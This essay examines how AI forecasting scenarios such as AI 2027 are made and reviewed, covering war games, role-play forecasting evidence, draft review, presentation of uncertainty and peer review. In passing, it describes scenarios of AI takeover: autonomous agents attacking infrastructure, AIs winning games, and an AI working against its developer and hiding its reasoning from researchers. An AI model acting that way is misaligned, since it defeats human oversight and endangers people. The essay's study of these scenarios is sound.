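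The project has also varied the starting assumptions, and one player compared two such games. In the first, a competent American government that feared losing control of AI led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, China had the competent government that feared losing control, and the AIs won easily. China had little to offer an American side that had more computing power and saw no need for a deal. Changing an assumption and playing again is a good way to learn, but one game of each kind can't separate the effect of the assumption from that of the players. Kokotajlo, for example, thought that China could have played more boldly.

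The *AI 2027* website gives three figures for the number of exercises. According to the front page, about 25 informed the scenario. The About page gives the number as more than a dozen, with hundreds of different people, and further down as over 30 iterations developed and run by the team. These figures are compatible if "more than a dozen" is a loose minimum and the count of over 30 includes games run after the scenario was finished. "Hundreds" of people fits the figure of 25 better, because a dozen games with up to 14 people each would reach at most 168. The About page has no list of games to confirm this.

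### RAND's Day After AGI exercises

RAND's exercises put all the players on the same side. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the Day After AGI series, which simulates a meeting of the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Each session takes two hours and has 10 to 16 players, who need no preparation. The facilitator chairs the meeting as the national security adviser. Each player represents a department's interests but doesn't have to imitate its head.

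In 2025, RAND ran a scenario called Robot Insurgency four times, each time with different people. In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, officials learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and begun to take over factories.

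RAND wrote both turns in advance, so the facilitator does not have to decide whether the players' plans work. The facilitator's opinions can therefore influence the exercise less than in the other two programs, but the exercise cannot show how China or the AI would react to what the players do.

The main finding is that the players' response depended on whom they blamed, and the possible responses conflicted. If China was behind the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter China from moving on Taiwan. If an AI was acting alone, they needed China's help to lock down networks before the AI spread. They also discussed steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that the attacker might have entered.

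Smith and colleagues conclude that the United States needs a way to trace such attacks quickly. The scenario's design makes this conclusion likely, because players don't know who the attacker is in the first turn and are asked to discuss it. The conflict between the responses to different culprits is more informative, because a government could otherwise assume that it can prepare for all of them at once. RAND is considering a version in which players can trace the attack quickly, which would show whether this helps them.

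Players in only one run noticed that the AI would probably have compromised the phone and data networks they needed to coordinate their response. Players in only two runs disagreed about the public's role. Some wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

Dedicated notetakers recorded the discussions, so the report often gives the number of runs in which an issue arose. Those counts need careful interpretation because RAND made small changes to the scenario between runs and the groups were very different. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials, and 11 of those were in the fourth run. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. An issue that all four groups raised is probably an obvious one, but a real cabinet might not handle it the same way.

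### Does role-play improve predictions?

Avin and colleagues justify role-play partly by its record as a forecasting method, much of which comes from the forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong. In Green's experiments, people read about a real conflict and chose the most likely decision from a list. Some used their own judgment, and game theorists drew on their expertise. Others acted out the conflict in the roles of the parties, and the decision they reached counted as their forecast. Green calls this last method simulated interaction.

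*Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement for Forecasting* (Green, 2004) reports forecasting results for eight conflicts. Game theorists got 31 percent of their forecasts right, students using their own judgment got 32 percent, and role-players got 62 percent. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, also tested structured analogies, in which forecasters compare a conflict with similar ones from the past. Expertise did not appear to improve accuracy, although the experts Green asked had expected it to.

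Green and Armstrong then tested whether people could get the same benefit by imagining themselves in each party's position. *Role Thinking* reports that 27 naval postgraduate students and 103 younger students tried this on nine conflicts, and that their accuracy was barely above chance.

| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Chance | 28% |
| Game theorists | 31% |
| Imagining each party's position, naval postgraduates | 31% |
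| Students' own judgment | 32% |
| Imagining each party's position, students | 33% |
| Structured analogies | 45% |
| Acting out the conflict | 60–62% |

The rows come from overlapping sets of conflicts, so small differences between them mean little. But acting out a conflict produced much more accurate forecasts than imagining it, which hardly beat chance. An author who writes a scenario alone has to rely on imagining how every government and company would react. This method probably does poorly because one person cannot easily follow several rounds of action and reaction between parties with different goals.

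In *Assessing Game Theory*, Armstrong (2002) reviewed Green's early results and concluded that biases in the study's design favored the game theorists, so the true advantage of role-play was probably even larger. Armstrong was not a neutral judge, since he had promoted the method for years. Knowledge at Wharton's *Role Playing as a Forecasting Tool* cites his work and a case from the Vietnam War, in which senior American officers used role-play to test the bombing of North Vietnam. Not bombing at all came out best, but the administration ignored the result, so nobody could see whether that course would have worked.

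Green's role-players dealt with a conflict between existing people or organizations and had a short list of possible decisions, one of which had really happened. By contrast, an AI exercise covers months or years, allows almost any move and includes a character unlike anything that has existed. Its players also make many decisions in a row. If role-players had a 62 percent chance of getting each of five decisions right, they would get all five right about 9 percent of the time.

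Green also collected 105 role-play forecasts for eight conflicts, or about 13 per conflict. The AI tabletop programs have rarely played the same situation that often without changing the rules or the starting point. His results are a good reason to act out a particular confrontation in a scenario, such as a negotiation between Washington and Beijing over a stolen AI, but they give much less reason to trust the ending of a four-hour game as a forecast.

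### What a forecaster can take from an exercise

Exercises are most useful for finding moves that an author has missed, because a single game can be enough to reveal one. If one player finds a way to cheat on an agreement that the story relies on, the author has to address it, even if nobody tries it in the next ten games. One such discovery was that an AI might control the government's own phone lines.

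Exercises also reveal conflicting incentives. Suppose an author's plot requires the leading company to stop development for six months, but everyone who plays its chief executive refuses because a rival is close behind. The author then has to explain why the real executive would act differently, or change the plot. The refusals do not prove that the real executive would refuse, because players have no shareholders, face no risk of prison and do not have to live with the consequences of their decisions.

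Tabletop exercises are a poor way to estimate probabilities. If a world war breaks out in 2 of 25 games, the 95 percent confidence interval for the chance of war runs from about 1 to 26 percent, even assuming the games are a random sample of possible futures. They are not a random sample, because the organizers' choices affect the results. If the organizers roll a six-sided die to set the AI's goals and assign hostile goals to four of its faces, about two-thirds of the games will have a hostile AI, however likely one is in reality.

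Playing more games would narrow the interval without removing this bias. Having facilitators with different views run the same starting situation would help more. If the government loses control of the AI under a pessimistic facilitator and keeps it under an optimistic one, the result depends largely on the facilitator's rulings. Inviting diplomats, soldiers or business executives who have no particular interest in AI risk would be a similar check on the players. People who volunteer for an exercise about an AI catastrophe probably find one more plausible than most people do.

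Tabletop exercises need records. A useful log would contain the starting situation, the players' backgrounds, every public and private move, the odds behind each dice roll and the facilitator's reasons for important rulings. If a game changes the plot of a scenario, the author could use the log to show whether a player's move or the facilitator's ruling caused the change.

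## Getting comments on drafts

The AI 2027 team asked outsiders to comment on successive drafts in Google Docs. Oliver Habryka, whose organization built the scenario's website, called it the most intense review he had seen for any big writing project. He recalled comments from dozens of people, possibly hundreds, across dozens of revisions.

### Who read AI 2027

The AI Futures Project says that hundreds of people reviewed the text. Kokotajlo said about a hundred gave comments. Both figures could be right if many readers sent nothing back. The team's website lists 79 readers who agreed to be acknowledged, including Yoshua Bengio and the philosopher William MacAskill, but not what each of them read or thought. The 79 include some people who worked on the forecasts, such as Jurkovic, who co-wrote the timelines forecast, and Tolga Bilge, one of the FutureSearch forecasters who supplied estimates.

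Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, is also listed in the acknowledgments. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he writes that he read "a little piece of it in draft". He admires the writing and calls the timelines appendix thoughtful, but he regards the scenario as fiction and objects that the authors gave no probabilities for its steps. Kokotajlo had told a reader that Marcus saw a draft and liked it. According to a comment on titotal's critique, the team had sent Marcus the full draft with all the background research. Being acknowledged therefore does not necessarily mean that a reviewer read the whole draft or agreed with it.

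Kokotajlo said that Dean Ball had also read a draft and liked it. Ball is more favorable to rapid AI development than Kokotajlo and at the time expected AGI later. He is not among the 79, so the list leaves out at least one reader whose good opinion would have helped the authors.

Far fewer people checked the timelines forecast. The team sent it to everyone who received the later drafts of the story, but one author thought almost none of them had looked at it. The team also asked a few people, mainly the FutureSearch forecasters, to review it specifically, but it wanted numbers from them and didn't ask about the model's structure. Nobody raised the problems that titotal later found. The large number of readers is therefore some evidence that the story had faced criticism, but almost no evidence that anyone had checked the model behind its dates.

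### What the comments changed

Very little is public about the comments on drafts, which are in private documents. The team credits Lisa Thiergart and David Abecassis with early ideas and feedback, and Abecassis wrote an alternative branch of the story that the website links to. When someone asked whether any reviewer had noticed how little the model's starting point affected its result, Habryka said he did not know and would have to look through the comments on about ten versions.

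When Kokotajlo and Lifland tried to reconstruct how their research had shaped the story, they could not recall whether their work on takeoff had changed how quickly the milestones follow one another. They did remember that, late in the process, they considered delaying the story's events by about a year after Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2027 to 2028. They decided against it because the rewriting would have taken a lot of time and would not really have changed the story's implications. That was a reasonable choice for the plot, but it meant the year in the title was no longer Kokotajlo's median.

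One critic, whom the team had interviewed early in the project, later complained that the title sacrificed credibility. The critic had not said so at publication because objecting seemed pointless. Kokotajlo replied that the team had not yet chosen a title when it spoke to the critic, but would probably have changed it if asked. People who comment on an early draft have not approved what the authors add later, and some critics will say nothing unless they expect the authors to listen.

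The *AI 2027* team explained some of its reasoning only after publication. In the scenario's slowdown ending, OpenBrain catches its AI working against it and locks the memory that the AI's copies share. In a post on reactions to the scenario, the team quotes Wei Dai, a LessWrong commenter, who asked why the AI lets this happen. Kokotajlo had already considered the problem but kept the plot because he thought that the AI might be much better at research than at company politics, or that the committee might act before the AI learned of the decision. Readers could have judged these answers from the start if the team had published them with the scenario.

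### Payments for errors and rival scenarios

At publication, the team offered money for criticism:

| What a critic provides | Payment |
|---|---|
| An error in the team's work | $100 |
| An argument that changes the team's mind on an important forecast, so that it would have written the scenario substantially differently | At least $250 |
| A high-quality alternative scenario | $2,500 |

It named three existing scenarios that would have met its standard for the largest prize: *AI and Leviathan*, *A History of The Future* and *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*. It also invited people who disagreed with a forecast to propose a bet.

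The team paid $500 each to titotal and Peter Johnson, according to *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. When it announced titotal's award in June 2025, the team acknowledged mistakes and unclear communication but maintained that its main conclusion stood. The changes the two critics prompted, along with a few of the team's own, eventually moved the median of Lifland's first method by 27 months.

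titotal had meant to ignore AI 2027 and wait for its predictions to fail, but decided to examine the model because the scenario kept spreading, including through a YouTube video with millions of views. Money was apparently not the motive. The critique is almost as long as the write-up it examines and has about a dozen original graphs. If it took 40 hours, $500 works out at $12.50 an hour. A payment like that is a decent way to thank a critic, but it probably won't attract one to a less famous scenario.

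The $2,500 offer led to a contest, and titotal responded with a story called *Slopworld*. The team recommends it as a guide to the future titotal expects, although titotal says it is not a forecast. The $500 was for finding mistakes, not for the story. Another writer, Yitzi, started from AI 2027 and added the kinds of shock it had left out. In Yitzi's story, *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline*, a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay rapid AI self-improvement into the next decade. The team agreed that this could happen.

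Two philanthropic funders have run larger contests of this kind. The Future Fund published its positions on several questions about AI, including how likely a catastrophe for humanity would be if someone built AGI by 2070. It also published the alternative positions that would significantly change its thinking, so entrants knew how far they had to move its estimates. The AI Futures Project's rule has no such threshold, so the team has to decide whether it "would have" written a different scenario.

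According to *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, the other funder awarded $225,000 to six entries in 2023. A representative of Open Philanthropy said afterward that the winning entries together had not changed the judges' views much, and that other employees might have picked different winners. The judges had been looking for the best challenges to their views, which need not be the ones that persuade them. A scenario team should say in advance whether it will pay for the best challenges or only for those that change its mind. If it chooses the latter, someone else should judge the entries, because otherwise the team would have to admit a serious mistake each time it made an award.

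### A procedure for reviewing a draft

The team should ask readers for their own estimates before showing them the draft. In an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1974, people watched a wheel stop at a number and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 when it stopped at 65. If an arbitrary number can influence people this much, a date from a respected forecaster probably can too. With FutureSearch's separate inputs, the forecast date for a superhuman coder was about three years later than with Lifland's. If the AI 2027 team had also asked its hundred or so commenters for a date first, it could have published their answers beside its own.

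Next, the team should recruit people who disagree with it and ask each of them a particular question. CFG asked its expert group general questions about plausibility and gaps, as well as targeted ones. For example, it asked biosecurity experts whether advanced AI could help someone develop biological weapons, and regional specialists about AI progress in China. It excluded people with direct ties to industry to avoid commercial influence, but company staff know things about AI development that outsiders don't. AI 2027's readers included people from AI companies. A team can invite them too, as long as it states where they work.

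The objections AI 2027 drew within weeks of publication can help a team decide what kinds of reviewers to look for. Max Harms expected several American companies to race closely, without a single leader like OpenBrain. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained thought the AI 2027 team underestimated China's chance of catching up or overtaking. Azeem Azhar calculated that US tariffs could raise the cost of a leading AI data center by 15 to 17 percent. The AI 2027 team answered that the computing power used for the largest AI grows about fourfold a year, so the increase would probably delay AGI by a few months at most. A team could have a discussion like this before publication and include the result in the scenario.

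Someone should also be assigned to run the code and paid for enough time to do it properly. AI 2027's timeline model had only about 300 lines, but a quick look was not enough to find its faults. *The practical value of flawed models* was written by someone who had tried the code but missed many of the problems that titotal found. A checker should enter absurd starting values, run the model backward and compare the code with the written description, since each of these tests exposed a fault in AI 2027's model. The check has to happen before the team commits to its dates, while they are still easy to change.

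The checker should show the findings to the authors before publishing them. titotal did this, and Lifland looked over the critique for factual errors. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, praised titotal for giving the authors this chance and for sharing the code behind the graphs.

Numbers in the text need checking too. Soon after the AI Futures Project launched *AI 2040: Plan A*, a reader noticed a footnote in which the world economy grows by "200x orders of magnitude" in the 2030s. The rest of the footnote makes clear that the authors meant roughly 200 times. The slip was harmless, but it went uncorrected during a year of work on the scenario.

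As comments come in, the team should log each objection, the version and passage it concerns, the authors' reply and any resulting change. CFG did part of this by gathering comments in internal notes, grouping similar ones, checking them for consistency and listing changes to make. It then published a few examples of the changes, such as fuller coverage of how AI could affect major economies. Publishing the log would also show which objections the authors rejected, and this can be done without naming people who want to stay anonymous.

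The AI Futures Project came closer to this with *AI 2040*. After AI 2027 appeared, a climate researcher suggested publishing experts' comments alongside such scenarios, and Kokotajlo liked the idea. For the new scenario, the team hired Richard Ngo as a part-time consultant to criticize drafts for a year. It adopted some of his suggestions, then asked him to publish his remaining objections at the launch, and did not review what he wrote. Ngo had advised removing every date after the agreement between the United States and China, because the pace from then on would depend on things nobody can predict. The team kept the dates and put 2040 in the title. Ngo disclosed that he was paid and warned against treating him as fully unbiased, but readers can see a substantial disagreement that would otherwise have stayed private.

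Finally, the team should state what each reader saw and did. For AI 2027, even the few details that have become public would make the acknowledgments much more informative:

| Reader | Part in the review | Later public position |
|---|---|---|
| Gary Marcus | Received the full draft, read a small part | Calls the scenario fiction |
| FutureSearch | Estimated inputs for the timeline model | Endorses the second method but expects later dates |
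| David Abecassis | Gave early ideas and feedback | Wrote an alternative branch |
| Steve Newman | Reviewed the text; which parts is not public | Expects at least one bottleneck to prevent the rapid takeoff |

CFG reports when it shared its draft and held its feedback sessions, but not which expert commented on which scenario. It says its expert group had 20 members, but its list has 18 names, including three of its own senior fellows.

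### What the procedure cannot fix

The authors still choose their readers, and they think first of people they know. Few people work on AI scenarios, so projects draw on the same people. Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on CFG's drafts, and Zershaaneh Qureshi of the research group Convergence Analysis is on both projects' lists. If the same people approve of two scenarios, their approval of the second adds little. One remedy is to let a critic choose some of the readers.

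The authors also decide which comments to answer, and they could leave an awkward objection out of the log. Commenters should therefore be free to publish their own comments once the scenario is out. This would also protect those who don't want their names to suggest agreement. titotal noted that AI 2027 presented itself as rigorous partly by mentioning "hundreds" of reviewers, including Bengio, even though some of them had seen only parts of it.

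## Saying what the forecast claims

After gathering comments, a team has to tell readers how much of its scenario to believe. *AI 2027* opens with an unhedged prediction that superhuman AI will have a bigger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. It presents its scenario as the team's "best guess" about what that might look like. On the same page, it calls this "an impossible task", like predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go, except that superhuman AI departs even further from past cases. It says the attempt is still worthwhile, just as it is worthwhile for the US military to game out a conflict over Taiwan.

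Comparing the scenario to military planning implies a weaker claim than calling it a "best guess". Officers who game out an invasion of Taiwan need not think one is likely, because the exercise is useful if it exposes a gap in their plans. But the authors also said their goal was "predictive accuracy", and hoped that concrete predictions would let people see years later who had been right. Readers could use the scenario to prepare, as planners use a war game, but those who wanted to know how soon AGI would come needed a probability, which the front page did not give.

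In a footnote to the "best guess" sentence, the original version of *AI 2027* disclosed that its authors' median timeline for AGI was "somewhat longer" than the scenario's, which was "something like our mode". The footnote omits the medians, which appear in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from January 2026. When *AI 2027* was published, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030.

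Even the claim about the mode varies. In a note added to the site in November 2025, the team said that 2027 had been its modal year for AGI. Lifland told Filan, more loosely, that nearly everyone on the team had 2027 at or near the top of their list. According to a box in the story, all the forecasters had 2027 as one of the most likely years for a superhuman coder, but the story reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. Someone could consistently think 2027 the most likely year for a superhuman coder and 2029 the most likely for superintelligence.

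### How the team chose the title

When the team surveyed its members on a name, Kokotajlo wanted one that echoed his 2021 essay. His first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", followed by "Crunchtime 2027" and "What Superintelligence Looks Like". By then, discussions had convinced him that the title should be short and include the number 27.

He gave this account in the comments on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI. With hindsight, Kokotajlo thought only the third of his choices would have been better than "AI 2027". He had used that title as an unofficial subtitle when he announced the scenario on LessWrong. It had its own problems, since the web address paired with it in the survey also contained the year, and one commenter counted only about seven paragraphs in the scenario that describe what superintelligence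 looks like.

Another commenter thought the year hardly mattered. They argued that if AI is clearly no ordinary technology by the end of 2027, nobody will hold the title against the team, and if it still looks like one, calling the scenario "AI 2029" would not have helped. That may be right about the team's reputation, but the title also affected how readers understood the scenario. Lifland told Filan that it made people focus on the date more than the team had expected. He was glad that many came away thinking AGI could arrive quickly, but some fixed on 2027 exactly, and others were annoyed to learn that it was not the team's median. Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", which was closer to Kokotajlo's view than the title was.

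The team also hoped that the two endings would keep readers from overestimating its confidence. But because the endings diverge so late, they show uncertainty about whether people keep control of AI, not about when AI becomes superhuman.

### How the most likely year can come before the median

A gap between mode and median is normal in forecasts like this. AGI cannot arrive in the past, but it could take decades longer than expected, so the distribution has a long tail of late dates. The lognormal distribution, which the team's timeline model also used, has this shape. Suppose the wait has a median of *m* years, and the natural logarithm of the wait has a standard deviation of σ. The probability density at *t* years is then proportional to

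(1/t) × exp(−(ln t − ln m)² / 2σ²)

The density peaks where its logarithm stops rising, which happens when ln t = ln m − σ². The most likely wait is therefore

mode = m × e^(−σ²)

Suppose a forecaster starts counting in January 2025, with a median wait of 5 years and a σ of 0.96. The mode is 5 × e^(−0.92), or about 2 years, which puts it at the start of 2027. The median falls at the start of 2030.

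| Year | Chance that AGI arrives that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5% | 5% |
| 2026 | 12% | 17% |
| 2027 | 13% | 30% |
| 2028 | 11% | 41% |
| 2029 | 9% | 50% |
| 2030 | 8% | 58% |

This forecaster can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while giving it only a 13 percent chance and giving a 70 percent chance that AGI will arrive later. With the same median and a σ of 0.3, the mode would be about 4.6 years, in the second half of 2029. A mode several years before the median therefore indicates great uncertainty, which readers can't see from a title that gives only the mode.

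AI 2027 did not use this curve, but its co-author Lifland held a fairly similar view at publication. He later wrote that the scenario had been at roughly his 80th percentile for speed, so he gave about a 20 percent chance to progress at least that fast.

A story can also run too fast because its author gives each stage its most likely length. Suppose ten stages follow one another, each with a median of six months and the same σ of 0.96. The most likely length of each is about 2.4 months, so a story written this way ends after two years. But the average stage lasts 9.5 months, so the average total is almost eight years. If the stages vary independently, even the most likely total is roughly six years. If the same cause slows all the stages, two years may still be the most likely total.

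Lifland described a similar effect in his own forecasts. His median dates for full coding automation and for AI that beats the top experts at nearly every cognitive task are three years apart, yet his median for the time between the two milestones is about 15 months. He also expects that time to be correlated with the time until coding automation. If coding automation comes early, both steps probably take less computing power and research than he had thought.

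Leaving out rare events adds to the problem. In an example Lifland gave Filan, something extraordinary has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, so at least one such event is about 60 percent likely over the 30 months from mid-2025 to the end of 2027. The team tried to avoid making the story too normal, but Lifland thinks it should probably have included more surprises. But he recognized that critics would have pointed to each one and correctly called it unlikely.

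### Why the whole story is improbable

The earlier ten-step story, in which each step was 80 percent likely given the ones before, had about an 11 percent chance of coming true. Adding another ten such steps lowers this to about 1 percent. For a ten-step story to have even odds, each step would have to be about 93 percent likely given the ones before. AI 2027 has far more than ten steps.

Marcus did a similar calculation with much lower probabilities. He supposed that the scenario depends on eight independent conditions and gave each what he called a generous 5 percent chance. The result is about 4 in 100 billion, which he concluded was far lower than his chance of being hit by an asteroid.

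Marcus assumed for simplicity that the conditions are independent, and that assumption accounts for most of this result. If AI systems become great at AI research on schedule, the later breakthroughs become more likely, because those systems help make them. If the first condition keeps its 5 percent chance and each of the other seven has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones are met, the total is about 1 percent, which is still low but more than 200 million times his figure. Marcus also notes that a missed condition may only delay the scenario. Its warning could then still be right even though its dates were wrong.

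Lifland accepts that the story as a whole is unlikely. He told Filan that the team tried to give its most likely answer on the most important points, such as whether AI develops its own goals and how involved governments get, then filled in details it knew were individually improbable. Any real future will also contain many details that nobody would have thought likely beforehand. If missing one of the ten steps doesn't change the chances of the others, all ten happen only 11 percent of the time, but at least seven happen 88 percent of the time. A story that gets seven of the ten steps right could be a very useful guide.

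This reply works only if forecasters say in advance which steps matter. Otherwise, they can dismiss every miss as a detail. AI 2027 explains the importance of at least one step well. In March 2027 of the story, the leading AI stops reasoning in written words and instead passes itself long lists of numbers that researchers cannot easily read. AI 2027 notes in a box that if this does not happen, something similar might, such as AIs learning to write innocent-looking reasoning. But if the first AIs to automate AI research still reason in mostly honest English, it says, people will find it much easier to notice when an AI has the wrong goals, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

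### The charge that guesses looked like science

Many critics objected more to how the team presented its guesses than to the guesses themselves. When the scenario launched, The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) had already called it "rigorously researched science fiction" and quoted Lifland saying that the team took what it thought would happen and tried to make it engaging.

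Marcus thinks the story was "crafted to look like science", with interactive graphs and numerous citations. He argues that it changes the subject when it reaches a hard technical question. For example, readers learn that the president has seen the company's third AI system in a briefing, but not how the company built it. He also points out that every forecaster in the timelines supplement allows for a superhuman coder arriving much later, possibly after 2050, which someone reading only the story would not know.

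A review of *AI 2027* in Inference Magazine makes a similar point about ranges. Lifland's 80 percent interval for the time needed to make a superhuman coder fast and cheap enough ran from one month to four years, and a concrete story cannot show that range. The reviewer also expects AI to progress very quickly, but thought the scenario read like a rationalization worked backward from its ending. One of its authors had called it a conservative position, but the reviewer considered its dates aggressive, and Lifland's own 20 percent figure supports the reviewer.

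Another critic looked for the basis of one number in the takeoff supplement, the estimate of 0.3 years between a superhuman coder and a superhuman AI researcher. The statistics relied on judgments such as a 30 percent chance that the second system would need more computing power than the first. The critic asked why the chance was 30 percent and not some very different number, and found no data that settled the question. Lifland agreed that the takeoff forecast was guesswork, but said the guesses weren't arbitrary because the team had spent longer on these questions than almost anyone else.

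Someone else followed a link in the passage about AI improving itself in 2027. The passage says that a training method had already brought minor successes in "self-improvement for general intelligence". The linked 2018 paper tested the method on five toy algorithmic tasks and left real-world tasks for future work. It shows that the method existed but is poor support for a claim about general intelligence.

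titotal found the clearest error, in a graph of rising time horizons that the team had also used to promote the scenario online. The site describes the curve as the output of a simplified version of the timeline model, but it did not closely match the model's typical path to a superhuman coder in March 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted this and apologized. In December 2025, the team added an actual trajectory from the model to the graph, along with two slower ones that reach a superhuman coder at Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians.

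### Lifland's answer and the text of the site

Lifland defended the front page's description of the scenario as a best guess "informed by" trends, war games and other sources. He said the team had never claimed that the scenario came from simple, well-tested extrapolations. He also stood by Kokotajlo's claim that the work was "deeply researched".

Lifland was less satisfied with the timelines supplement, which does not prominently state that many of its inputs are judgments. He thought readers could infer this from its opening graph, where different forecasters reach very different dates. He admitted that he might be a hypocrite, since the same omission in earlier forecasts had frustrated him. Still, he hesitated to add a disclaimer because he feared that people outside his community would conclude the forecast was useless. A commenter replied that leaving it out could do more harm by exposing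 the forecast to critiques like titotal's. Lifland also acknowledged that Alexander and others had sometimes cited the supplements' length as a reason to take the scenario seriously, which could mislead people.

Most of the relevant admissions were on the site from the start, but a reader had to look for some of them:

| What the authors disclosed | Where it was at launch |
|---|---|
| The scenario is a best guess at an "impossible task" | Front page |
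| Their medians for AGI are later than the story's date | Footnote to the front page |
| Uncertainty grows greatly after 2026, and progress in 2027 could be about five times slower or faster | Box at the end of 2026 in the story |
| They are guessing at the strategy of AIs more capable than people, like predicting a much better player's chess moves | Box at October 2027 in the story |
| Different forecasters get very different dates | Timelines supplement |
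| Many of the model's inputs are judgments | Not stated prominently |

The site therefore did not hide the authors' uncertainty, but the critics are right that it did not make clear how much of the research was judgment. The graph made this worse because it appeared to show a calculation leading to the story's date.

The research in the supplements did change the authors' own forecasts. In February 2025, Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2028, mainly because of the argument behind the supplement's second method. Lifland's median moved earlier while he was working on the model. The story kept its old date, however, so a reader who trusted that date because of the supplements was drawing the wrong conclusion from them.

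The critic of the takeoff supplement thought that the site had enough disclaimers and that more would not help, because 193 pages of statistics and footnotes suggest precision regardless. That is probably true of general statements such as "we are highly uncertain". A number, as in "we give this a 20 percent chance", is harder to misread, and readers can see from it how much to rely on the story even if they skip everything else.

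### What a front page should state

A scenario's opening paragraph should give the median date for a named AI milestone and the probability that AI reaches it by the story's date. The AI 2027 team could have written that 2027 was its most likely year for AGI, but that Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. This would have taken no more space than listing its sources. It might also have prevented several newspapers from later comparing the old modal year with a new median, which exaggerated how far the team's forecasts had moved. The AI Futures Project called this comparison a mistake, but acknowledged that it had not reported the old medians very prominently.

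A sentence that gives a forecast number should also name the person whose forecast it is. The website for the team's later model at first showed dates calculated from Lifland's inputs, with an explanation beside them that identified the inputs as his. Journalists still reported the dates as Kokotajlo's, and the team eventually changed the default to his inputs. Reporting a team average instead would hide a disagreement of several years between the two main forecasters.

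The page should also separate measurements from judgments. For the timeline model, the team could have said that the past growth in time horizons came from METR's tests, while the forecasters chose the horizon a superhuman coder needs and how quickly doublings get easier. Lifland wrote in a draft disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". Naming the two or three judgments that affect the date most would be more useful, because readers who disagree with one would know what to change.

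Finally, forecasters should say what would change their minds. The AI 2027 team offered to pay people who changed its mind, but the front page of AI 2027 did not say what evidence would be enough. The Inference Magazine reviewer worked out that, in the team's analysis, AI would go from handling four-hour tasks at the start of 2026 to handling tasks of two years and seven months by the end of that year. The team could have made this a test by naming a task length for the end of 2026 below which it would consider its story too fast, and saying how far it would then move its dates.

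## Whether journal peer review suits this work

The AI 2027 team chose its own readers and decided which of their comments to act on. After titotal's critique appeared in June 2025, several writers debated whether a journal should have done both instead.

### The exchange of June 2025

The economist Tyler Cowen called the critique "excellent" in *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* (2025), a short post on the blog Marginal Revolution. He had been saying for years that "AI doom talk needs traditional peer review and formal modeling", and he thought the episode vindicated him. He also linked to a reply from some of AI 2027's authors, which he called a "not very good non-response".

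Zvi Mowshowitz found Cowen's conclusion absurd. "This is the peer! This is the review!" he wrote. He thought the way to get a thoughtful critique was to publish a detailed answer that is partly wrong, listen to the feedback and improve the model. He considered traditional peer review completely broken.

The pseudonymous blogger dynomight (2025) took much the same side in *Thoughts on the AI 2027 discourse*, which gives a comic account of how a paper gets into a journal. In this account, the authors write in arcane language, cite everyone who might review them and hide the flaws. Unpaid, distracted reviewers give the paper a quick look. If the journal rejects it, the authors send it to another. Years later a reader notices something suspicious and emails the authors, who never respond. Dynomight would prefer that an author post ideas quickly, a critic publish a friendly but unsparing critique,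 and the author accept some of it and explain why the rest is wrong or unpersuasive. Dynomight thought this was roughly what had happened with AI 2027.

A commenter on LessWrong replied that Mowshowitz had misunderstood what journals are for. The commenter argued that a journal's anonymous reviewers and independent editor would have given the authors this kind of criticism before publication, then judged whether the revisions were good enough. The commenter added that most of AI 2027's audience could not check a simulation and would take pages of serious-looking analysis as a sign that the authors knew what they were doing.

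Cowen's conclusion doesn't follow from the episode alone. titotal showed that the model had serious errors and that an outsider could find them without a journal, but Cowen would also need to show that a journal's reviewers would have found them. Mowshowitz also generalizes from one case. The model attracted a thorough critic, and we can infer little from that about models that attracted none. As for formal modeling, AI 2027 already had a formal model, and titotal found the errors in it.

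The argument also mixes up several questions: how many errors reviewers find, how soon they find them, who picks the reviewers, whether the authors must respond, and what an ordinary reader learns. Journals do much better on some of these than on others.

### How many errors reviewers catch

Researchers have tested reviewers by planting errors in manuscripts. In a 1998 study, Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight weaknesses to a paper that a medical journal had accepted and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned reports commented on an average of two weaknesses. According to *The Peer Review Process*, none spotted more than five.

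*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes a larger trial at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, in which 607 reviewers received the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training some of the reviewers after the first paper made little difference. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve error detection.

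Journals usually ask more than one reviewer, which helps if they notice different things. If each reviewer has a 29 percent chance of spotting any given error (2.58 out of nine) and they work independently, three reviewers would find about 64 percent of the errors between them, and it would take seven to find 90 percent. The real gain is probably smaller because some errors are easier to see than others, so a second reviewer will often find the same ones as the first. In all three *BMJ* papers, the error that reviewers found most often was biased randomization, a faulty way of assigning patients to treatments.

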